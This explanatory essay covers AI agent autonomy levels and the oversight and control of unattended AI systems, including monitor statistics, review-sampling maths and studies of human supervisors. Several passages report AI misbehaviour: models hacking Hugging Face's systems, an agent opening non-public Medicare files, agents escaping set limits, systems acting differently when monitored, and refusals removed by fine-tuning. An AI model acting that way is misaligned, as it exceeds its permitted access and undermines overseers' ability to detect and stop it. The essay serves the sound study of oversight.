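Most of what the public knows about how people use agents comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed account, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. For Claude Code, its own coding agent, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. For its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, it could see only individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, and it took a random sample of 998,481. Claude classified the data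 because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting most of it by hand.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual build-up of trust, helped by users adjusting the settings to their preferences. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to leave the agent alone from the start, which could also explain part of the rise.

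More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of good monitoring. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. The study also does not count the errors that users failed to notice.

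Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it treated users as consultants more often than as approvers, even though the default settings require approval.

The 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they presumably leave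 out many of the runs with the least human contact.

Anthropic estimates that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls on its API, and that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the software is moderating it. When Claude reported no involvement, the researchers found that it was nearly always right. Involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

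The second figure is low, but it still represents about 8,000 calls in the sample. Because the sample counts calls rather than deployments, it gives extra weight to programming, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times and most edits are easy to undo. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in other fields, such as customer service. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, or see whether anyone reviewed the results later.

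Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action an agent takes. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the study doesn't compare how much harm agents do with and without approval. The recommendation may still be right, because people who approve hundreds of actions tend to stop reading them.

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on its own use of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. (Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.) They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 1,000 a day per agent. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked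 about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human.

These numbers put Anthropic's other claims about human involvement in context. The company rates its work on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint, it places 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, and none at AL5. People can't be following the agents step by step at AL4, so supervision presumably means that they set tasks and judge results, while software does nearly all the checking in between.

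### Agents that no user addresses

Feng and colleagues define the user as the human or AI that issues the initial request. This definition works well when somebody types a question and waits for the answer, but less well for agents that start on a schedule.

Suppose an accountant sets up an agent in March to compare invoices with payments at 2 a.m. every day and send reminders to customers who owe money. The agent must ask her before sending a reminder for more than $10,000. A timer starts each run, but it is neither a human nor an AI, so her instruction in March has to count as the initial request for every run. She is an approver by design, which puts the agent at L4.

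One night in June, the agent finds a debt of $15,000 and asks her to approve a reminder while she is asleep. If it waits for her answer, she is an approver. If it sends the reminder after an hour without a reply, she had no real chance to object. Now suppose she left the firm in May and nobody reads her mailbox. The agent is still at L4 because its design hasn't changed, but nobody fills the role of approver.

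"Observer" is an even less reliable description. L5 requires that a user can read the log and switch the agent off, but not that anyone does. An agent whose log an engineer watches all day is at the same level as one whose log nobody has opened. Automated health checks of computer systems and the monitoring of email for urgent messages were among the most autonomous groups of tool calls in Anthropic's February data, and Claude rated both as low-risk. An unread log may be acceptable for such tasks, but the level's name should not suggest that someone is watching.

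The definition of a user explicitly covers agents that start other agents. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. This arrangement is no longer exotic. A later study by Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of activity, one of which includes orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines.

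Software can therefore fill any of the five roles. For example, a programmer could give a task to an L5 agent, which starts twenty L2 agents and collaborates closely with each. All twenty could hold accurate certificates for L2, the level with the most frequent communication between user and agent, while the programmer has only a log and an off switch. This is a serious problem for Feng and colleagues' suggestion that a developer could cite an L3 certificate as evidence of safety in high-stakes work, because the agent will consult its user before acting. If the user is a second copy of the same model, it may well make the same mistake and agree.

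The scale that ends at A4 partly addresses this problem by treating the power to delegate as its own level, but it still grades what an agent may do, not whether any person takes part. For agents without an obvious user, a deployer could drop the word "user" and state who set the task, who receives the agent's questions, who can stop it, and what it does if nobody replies. For the reminders in June, the answers might be that a former employee set the task, nobody receives the agent's questions, the IT department can stop it, and it sends the reminders even if nobody replies. An auditor would learn much more from these answers than from "L4".

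### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, a position that *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) shares. They reviewed research and marketing material on agents and considered how 14 values, among them accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as a model gains control over what a program does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

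1. The more control people cede to an agent, the more risks arise. Errors build up over many steps, and actions that are safe individually can combine to cause harm.
2. At the four lower levels of their scale, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders.
3. An agent that can write and run any code could cause breaches that nobody foresaw and could override human control.
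4. Semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and recognised the error.

The paper's assessments are qualitative, and it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm at each level. The false alarm is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but the computers involved weren't writing their own code. The false alarm supports human checks where an error would be catastrophic, a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The fourth step is also in some tension with the paper's own analysis, in which agents become more helpful with every level.

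Mitchell and colleagues consider arguments for full autonomy, including that complete agents would help people understand human intelligence and that strong AI could compensate for human error. Others expect AGI to be fully autonomous and hope that it would help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too. This answer is stronger if autonomy and capability are separate, as Feng and colleagues maintain, because most of the hoped-for benefits seem to come from what such a system could do, not from people being unable to stop it.

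Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. The first is work so complex that a user's interventions demonstrably make the result worse. That would justify preventing the user from editing the work but not from halting it, and an L5 agent still has an off switch. The second is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

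An L5 agent in a closed environment may not fall under the ban, since it works within limits that people have set, but a coding agent that asks before every command might if the ban is read literally. People who disagree about "fully autonomous agents" may therefore have different products in mind. They also disagree about whether such agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* reports that none are in operation yet, while Feng and colleagues had already placed two research systems at L5.

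Another difficulty, seen in Anthropic's data, is that risk depends heavily on the task. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude rated the handling of metallic sodium in laboratories 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, and automated health checks 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Deployers may grant autonomy mainly where little can go wrong, and the same laboratory work could be more dangerous without supervision, so these scores don't refute the first step of the argument. But they suggest that a ban based on autonomy alone would cover many harmless agents.

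The argument is most convincing as a case for banning agents that can remove or escape the limits people set for them. A developer may not know that an agent can do this. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face's systems. Anyone who defends an L5 agent by saying its environment is closed should therefore have to show that the agent can't get out.

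## Oversight and control of systems that run unattended

A closed environment restrains an AI agent even when nobody is watching, but a log of the agent's actions is useful only if somebody reads it. Policies and standards often call both "oversight" or both "control". Manheim and Homewood warn that using one term for both makes supervision hard to design and evaluate, and they propose separate definitions.

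### Control, oversight and overseers

In their account, control means operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to management and governance. It detects failures, corrects them, or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. For example, a speed limiter in a lorry is control, while a monthly check of its speed records is oversight.

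Manheim and Homewood call oversight active when people monitor the running system and intervene or repair its mistakes, and passive when people have no continuous part in it. They also divide it by purpose:

- **Preventative** oversight looks for a failure before it does harm. A team may attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, or software may detect an anomaly and call someone who can step in.
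- **Remedial** oversight corrects failures that have already happened, for instance through appeals to a human reviewer.
- **Non-reactive** oversight corrects nothing directly. Reports of accidents and near misses are an example, since they mainly help people avoid a repetition.

Preventative oversight always requires some form of control. For example, an anomaly detector cannot prevent harm if the person it alerts has no way to stop the system.

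Whether a measure is control or oversight also depends on what counts as part of the system. A quality inspector who rejects a faulty product is exercising control if the factory treats her as part of the production line, and oversight if it treats her as separate from it. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to the factory's management but want the documentation to state what the inspection is for and how it achieves that.

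Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared" for the role and can consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because nobody has an objective standard for "safe enough".

The two accounts disagree about limits that people set in advance. Manheim and Homewood classify a spending limit as control. For Baum and Laux, a person who sets the limit, inspects the results and revises the limit is correcting the system from outside and may qualify as an overseer. Baum and Laux also treat real-time intervention as central to an overseer's job, while Manheim and Homewood say that oversight triggers the intervention and that the intervention itself is control. The accounts also differ on liability law. Manheim and Homewood count it as oversight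 because it gives firms a reason to prevent harm. It creates no overseer in Baum and Laux's sense, because it doesn't put anybody in a position to monitor a system.

The two accounts differ largely because they classify different things, and a deployer can use both. The first helps it list its measures and ask what each would prevent or detect, while the second helps it ask whether anybody is ready to act. The accountant's invoice agent might have a spending limit, an alarm and a complete log, but it has no overseer if the alarm goes to the mailbox of someone who left in May.

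Baum and Laux recommend layered oversight when the person best placed to oversee a process also takes part in it. One person monitors individual decisions, another reviews overall patterns, and a third checks that the organisation follows its rules. By design, no one monitors an unattended system's individual decisions, so its deployer has to rely on the other two layers and on automatic controls.

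### What makes a system controllable

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, describes what a system must offer to whoever controls it. It sets two conditions:

1. The system can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

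A grid controller fails the first condition if it gives no readings, even if it accepts a shutdown command, and fails the second if it ignores commands, even if it displays everything. The specification calls the places where a controller can act "control points", which may be physical switches or software functions.

Under the ISO/IEC specification, the controller can be a person or "another external agent", such as a monitoring program. A system can therefore be fully controllable even when nobody is controlling it. ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so the deployer still has to provide a person to oversee the system.

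The specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts every uncertain state as unsafe. This suits unattended systems well. If a remote pump stops reporting, for example, its operator should treat the silence as a fault under this definition, even if no alarm has arrived. The specification also defines an "out of control state", in which a system can't receive or execute feasible instructions. A broken connection or a security problem can cause this state, so the problem that requires an operator to intervene may also prevent them from doing so.

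### The means available

Suppose an insurer lets software decide 2,000 small claims a day, and nobody looks at a claim before the customer receives the decision. The insurer has six main ways to supervise the software.

| Means | What it can catch | How late | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Actions that cross a defined line | Before the action takes effect | The line covers the harm, and the system can't get round it |
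| Alarms | Departures from a normal range | Minutes to days, plus the response time | A sound baseline, a threshold and somebody who responds |
| Stop functions | Nothing alone; they end a failure that a person or program has detected | After detection | The system still receives commands, and stopping does less harm than continuing |
| Safe fallback state | Loss of a sensor, a connection or the main function | Almost at once, if the system recognises the loss | A safe state exists and lasts until help arrives |
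| Logs | Anything they record, including patterns across many decisions | Whenever somebody reads them | Complete and accurate records, and a reader who understands them |
| Review of samples | Plausible-looking errors that pass every automatic check | Often weeks | A reviewer who can establish the right answer |

Of these means, only limits can act before the first harmful decision without having to detect a fault. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for human supervision, so engineers control them through limits in the design. Medical infusion pumps have permitted ranges for dose and flow, and industrial robots work inside cages. But a limit doesn't catch errors within the permitted range. An infusion pump limited to 10 millilitres an hour can still deliver 8 to a patient who needs 2.

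Someone may also remove a limit on a system. For example, if a developer has trained a language model to refuse dangerous requests, a user with sufficient access can train it further until it complies. Manheim and Homewood call this a failure or circumvention of control, rather than a lack of control. The distinction matters because it determines whether an investigator would ask why a safeguard failed or why nobody built one.

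Operators need to define normal behavior before they can set an alarm for anomalies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. Practitioners wanted performance baselines, and thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review or correction. One said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had been detected.

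An alarm's threshold determines which errors it can find. Suppose the insurer's software normally refuses 8% of claims, or 160 a day. If claims are independent, the daily number of refusals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 12. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound above 196 refusals or below 124, and would give roughly one false alarm a year. If a faulty update refused 50 extra claims a day, the alarm would probably catch it on the first day. It would almost certainly miss a fault that wrongly refused two customers a day, because two extra refusals are small compared with the normal variation. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would cause about 17 false alarms a year and still not catch the smaller fault.

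Slow change is harder to detect than a sudden fault. Rao and colleagues list drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, among the barriers to monitoring. If the insurer recalculates its baseline every month from recent decisions, a refusal rate that creeps from 8% to 12% over two years may never set off the alarm. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would catch the change, but it would also go off if more customers had begun to submit bad claims.

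Some alarms monitor how devices perform rather than what they decide. *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (Ottun, 2025) presents a method that uses performance measurements from the devices in a distributed AI system to find irregularities and flag them for human review. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to each decision, but it can miss a device that runs normally while applying a wrong rule.

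A stop function cannot act until a problem is detected, and harm can build up faster than people can react, as it did at Knight Capital. An unattended system therefore needs at least one stop that software can trigger. The system also has to stop at a sensible point. ISO/IEC defines an atomic operation as one that a system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. If the insurer's software halts after it closes a claim but before it pays the customer, the stop creates an error, so the two steps should form one atomic operation.

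Fallback states can become unsafe when a system's use changes. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This works only if someone notices, which may not happen once the car starts making deliveries with nobody inside. A design that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain fails in a similar way if the passengers are children. The operator therefore has to reassess the fallback whenever the use changes, even if the car and its software stay the same.

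Logs let an investigator use one known error to find others like it, but this is difficult when the records are scattered. Participants in NIST's workshops described problems with logging across distributed infrastructure. According to one paper in the review, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. Logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, so an outside auditor may have to rely on extracts the company has chosen.

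### How long an error can go unnoticed

Sample review is the usual way to find errors that trigger no alarm. How quickly it works depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of decisions that are wrong
- *s*, the share of decisions that people review
- *d*, the probability that a reviewer recognises a wrong decision as wrong

A decision leads to a detected error only if it is wrong, is sampled and has its error noticed. The probability of all three is *e·s·d*, so the expected number of decisions up to and including the first detected error is 1/(*e·s·d*).

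Suppose one in a thousand of the insurer's decisions is wrong, reviewers read 2% of them, and they recognise 60% of the errors they see. Then *e·s·d* is 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.000012, and reviewers catch their first error after an average of about 83,000 decisions, which contain about 83 errors. At 2,000 claims a day, this takes about six weeks, during which the reviewers read about 1,670 claims. Even reviewers who begin with full attention may find it hard to stay attentive over so many correct decisions.

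The wait varies widely around the average. In one case out of twenty, it exceeds 250,000 decisions, which would take this insurer about four months and include some 250 errors. If the insurer finds no errors for two months, it shouldn't conclude that its software makes none.

The expected number of errors before detection is 1/(*s·d*), which doesn't depend on the error rate. If the software became ten times more accurate, the reviewers would need over a year to find their first error, but about 83 customers would still have received a wrong answer by then. To reduce that number, the insurer has to review more claims or review them better. To find an error after 20 wrong decisions on average, its reviewers would have to read 8.3% of all claims, or 167 a day instead of 40. At ten minutes a claim, this takes 28 hours of work a day instead of about seven.

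This calculation also helps decide how often to monitor a system, a question that Rao and colleagues leave open. Practitioners asked whether to monitor on a schedule or after particular events, and one wondered whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. An insurer can start from the number of errors it will accept and work back to a sampling rate. It should then allow for the delay before anyone reads the sample. If an update made every decision wrong, the formula would predict a discovery after about 83 claims, or one hour's work for the software, but a team that opens the sample on Fridays might not see any of the errors for a week.

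The formula assumes that every decision has the same, independent probability of being wrong, that the sample is random, and that reviewers have the same chance of recognising every error. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the software refuses every claim from a newly built housing estate because the estate is missing from its map. Two such claims arrive each day, so *e* is still 0.001, and the first one should enter the sample after about 50,000 decisions, or 25 days. A reviewer who knows the estate will recognise the error, but one who works from the same outdated map will approve that refusal and every later one.

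An average detection rate of 60% could therefore mean that reviewers always recognise 60% of the errors and never the rest. The formula would still predict a first discovery after 83,000 decisions, but the errors they never recognise could continue indefinitely. Manheim and Homewood similarly distinguish fallible reviewers from those who lack the understanding to find a certain type of failure. Further review helps with fallibility but not with missing knowledge. The insurer could measure *d* by adding claims with known errors to the sample, but this would test only the kinds of error that somebody had thought of.

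Systematic errors are easier to trace than random ones. Finding one random error does little to help a reviewer locate the other 82, but once the reviewer understands the problem with the map, the insurer can search its logs for every claim from the estate and correct them all in an afternoon.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple metric of supervision where nothing better exists. With 2% coverage and 60% detection, the insurer scores 1.2% even if it remedies every error it finds. By this measure, the review is almost worthless to customers. The metric is fair for random errors, but it understates the value of a sample that reveals a pattern.

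All of this assumes that a reviewer can find out the right answer. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Feedback can also hide errors, and Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing as an example. If software predicts more crime in a district and sends more officers there, they will probably record more offences, and the records will seem to confirm the prediction. A larger sample of those records wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the police would need evidence that doesn't depend on where the software sent them, such as a survey of victims.

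### A case that worked: cooling data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers were in the loop, deciding whether to implement each recommendation. The system reduced the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). On 17 August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, by Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. Operators still supervised the system but no longer approved its actions.

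According to ITWeb, the system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy consumption. The system chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints and sent them to the data centre, where local controls verified them. ITOps Times reports that the system had eight safety mechanisms.

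The autonomous system began with a 12% improvement and reached around 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*. The 40% reported for the advisory stage is higher, but the figures may cover different sites and use different baselines, so the difference doesn't show that the managers' involvement saved energy.

Several features made this a good candidate for unattended operation. The main dangers involve physical quantities such as temperature and pressure, which sensors can measure within minutes, so operators soon learn whether an action was right. Engineers know the safe ranges and can write them down as limits. The AI's mistakes can't reach the equipment unless they pass the local check by a second system. The two years of recommendations presumably let staff see where the AI's advice was poor before it could act alone.

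The published percentages, however, come from Google and measure energy. They don't measure how often the local controls rejected an action or operators took over, which would be better evidence about the safeguards. The case therefore supports the claim that direct control can save energy under these conditions more strongly than any claim about its safety.

### A case of late detection: the Medicare portal

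In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and this was detected late. The resulting loss of confidentiality is difficult to repair. Manheim and Homewood use bank fraud as an example of errors that retrospective review can fix at an acceptable cost, since a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment the next day can often reverse it. After a file has been opened, its owner can close the security gap and trace any copies, but cannot undo the disclosure.

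Supervision has to prevent harms of this kind mainly by limiting access, because even a perfect review of the logs would come too late to protect the first file. Early detection still matters because it can protect later files.

Manheim and Homewood argue that even late detection can give managers a reason to reduce risks, keep a failure from recurring and warn other firms. Because these benefits depend on disclosure, Manheim and Homewood see a strong argument against allowing firms to keep accidents secret. They also point out that firms have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look for them very hard.

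When an agent reaches another organisation's system, the evidence may also be split between the deployer's logs and the other organisation's. The deployer can see the agent's task, the other organisation can see which files were opened, and either may need the other's records to understand what happened. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability, and asked who could act on a finding. A deployer should settle those questions before leaving an agent unattended on the open internet, including how an outsider can reach someone who can stop the agent.

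### Limits in an environment that nobody fully understands

Limits worked for cooling partly because engineers understand pumps and fans. Manheim and Homewood think this condition is general, citing work in control theory from the 1960s and 1970s according to which control requires a known system and sufficient feedback. They consider it impossible to design controls that limit a system's failures if the context changes or nothing constrains what the system can do. An agent that browses the web and runs its own code seems to be such a system.

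The objection holds for limits that are supposed to guarantee good behaviour, because nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do on the internet. Limits that only restrict the size of a harm require much less knowledge. If Knight Capital had connected its $2 million account limit to an automatic stop, the limit could have contained most of the loss before anyone understood the fault. The engineers would have needed to know only how to measure the position and where to block an order.

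This reply works only for harms that can be measured at a point the system's actions must pass through. Spending and electricity use usually can be. Leaks of confidential information often can't, because releasing one short file can do more damage than releasing a million harmless ones. A spending limit, for example, would have made no difference to the files on the Medicare portal.

A deployer can also list the few websites, files and tools that an agent may use and block everything else, instead of listing what the agent must not do. The deployer then has to understand only the items on the list and the barrier around them. However, an agent that may visit only ten websites can't do open-ended research. The barrier can also fail. Rao and colleagues note that a system might behave differently when it detects monitoring, so good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that the barrier will hold.

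Manheim and Homewood mention research on models of the world that would support provable claims about what an AI system can do, which might eventually replace limits designed for one application at a time. Until then, they are hopeful about supervising limited, well-understood systems but caution against treating either control or oversight as sufficient for the rest. Their caution seems right for agents with broad access, though it applies to the access as much as to the agent. A model that is reasonably safe to leave overnight with a copy of one database and no network connection may be unsafe with an administrator's password, even for ten minutes.

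## How well people supervise automated systems

An alarm, a log or a random sample of decisions protects people only if somebody understands what it reveals and acts on it. Psychologists began studying how well people do this long before there were AI systems to supervise. Their findings, and newer ones on AI, give good reason to doubt that many existing arrangements work well, but they don't show that human supervisors are useless.

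### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
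- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account.

A bank's fraud analyst lacks causal power if the system blocks a customer's card whatever she clicks. She lacks self-control if she is too tired to concentrate, and she may lack fitting intentions if her bonus depends on how many cases she closes.

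The first three conditions are also common requirements for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues describe an effective supervisor as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A deployer that denied a supervisor the power or knowledge to prevent a failure therefore can't fairly blame her for it.

These conditions describe the supervisor, but the aim of oversight is to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can do this in three increasingly demanding ways: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or they and the system together make better decisions than either would alone.

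Their framework also treats oversight as a deliberately assigned job, often divided into layers much like those Baum and Laux recommend. Low-contact systems usually need these layers, because the person who reads the monthly figures is rarely the one who can change the software.

Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three steps: the supervisor must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The bank analyst who hadn't heard about the volcanic eruption lacked the right information, so training her to read fraud scores more carefully wouldn't have helped.

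Measuring harm is harder than checking a list of conditions. A deployer would need to know what would have happened without the supervisor, and few are likely to run that comparison. Researchers have mostly measured narrower things, such as how many wrong answers people catch or how they experience the work.

### The power to change something

In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared participants who had a meaningful choice with others who did not. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The experiment recorded what people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, it suggests that supervisors who can't affect the outcome may also stop feeling that they understand it.

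The eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant had a similar problem, because they never knew whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues followed them for three months through weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. The tutors found the work mostly tolerable and felt free to do it their own way, but it was repetitive and gave them little connection with students or each other.

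For the final weeks, the team made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases created some sense of community, but the tutors still doubted their influence. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing link between what supervisors do and how the system behaves.

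Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and the study examined the tutors' experience of the work rather than how many bad answers they missed, so it doesn't establish that discouraged reviewers catch fewer errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which supplied the ideas for the new interface, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

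### The ironies of automation

The classic account of why supervision is difficult is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them.

Two of her ironies concern the designer. The designer may regard the operator as unreliable and want to remove them, but designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, according to the paper as quoted in Inner Airmanship (2018). The designer also leaves the operator with whatever tasks he couldn't work out how to automate, so the operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for doing them.

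Other ironies concern the operator's ability to take over. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's observation that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. Three things can go wrong:

- Skills fade without use, so an operator who rarely controls the process by hand does it less well when she has to.
- Her understanding of how the process behaves develops best through use and feedback, and automation gives her less of both.
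- She may not know the current state of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so that they can get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow for this.

The last of these is a loss of situation awareness. Together they mean that the more reliable a system is, the less practised the person who must step in when it fails.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this to current AI and claims that the risk of poor oversight rises with capability. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%. The strongest version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. A reviewer who would have got the answer wrong is at a disadvantage, although checking can be easier than answering. For example, a programmer who couldn't have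 written a piece of code may be able to run it and see that it fails.

Even if supervisors get worse as systems improve, the public may still be safer. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and a practised supervisor catches 80 of them. A better version makes only ten errors, and the supervisor, now out of practice, catches two. She catches 20% of the errors instead of 80%, but the number she misses falls from 20 to eight. The decline in supervision is therefore a poor argument for keeping systems unreliable, but a better one against counting on supervisors to catch the errors that remain, especially if these are the rare and serious ones.

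*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the tendency to treat human variability as a liability that designers should control or eliminate. It argues that few safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. One Lion Air crew, for example, stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed.

### Checking an agent's work

Computer-use agents operate a web browser much as a person would, and most give the user a record of their steps to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people can find errors using these records. They ran three studies, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company and already knew something about agents.

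In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six cases, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that recorded three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

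The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a text with citations, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

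For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers per version, with about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Hedges' *g* in the table is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

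| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the small gain in the first row comes from two correct answers that they rejected with the ordinary display. The new interface probably saved some time, but participants who missed an error with it were more confident in their mistake. With so few participants, all three estimates are imprecise.

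These participants also had an easier job than most supervisors. They knew their task was to check answers, they saw one answer at a time, and half of the answers contained errors. A supervisor who sees one error in a thousand decisions would probably catch a smaller share of the errors. The 60% detection rate in the earlier example of the insurer's sample reviews may therefore be optimistic.

### Staying attentive

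Even a supervisor with good information may stop paying attention to it. *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge, who cited 1950 research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so a machine has to do it. Somebody still has to notice if that machine breaks down.

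Sterz and colleagues count such lapses as failures of self-control, as they define it. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the oversight is ineffective no matter how conscientious the supervisor is.

Another problem is automation bias. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition of it as using the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An alert analyst may look at every payment, yet take a high fraud score as sufficient reason to block the card. The bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to focus elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, people may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

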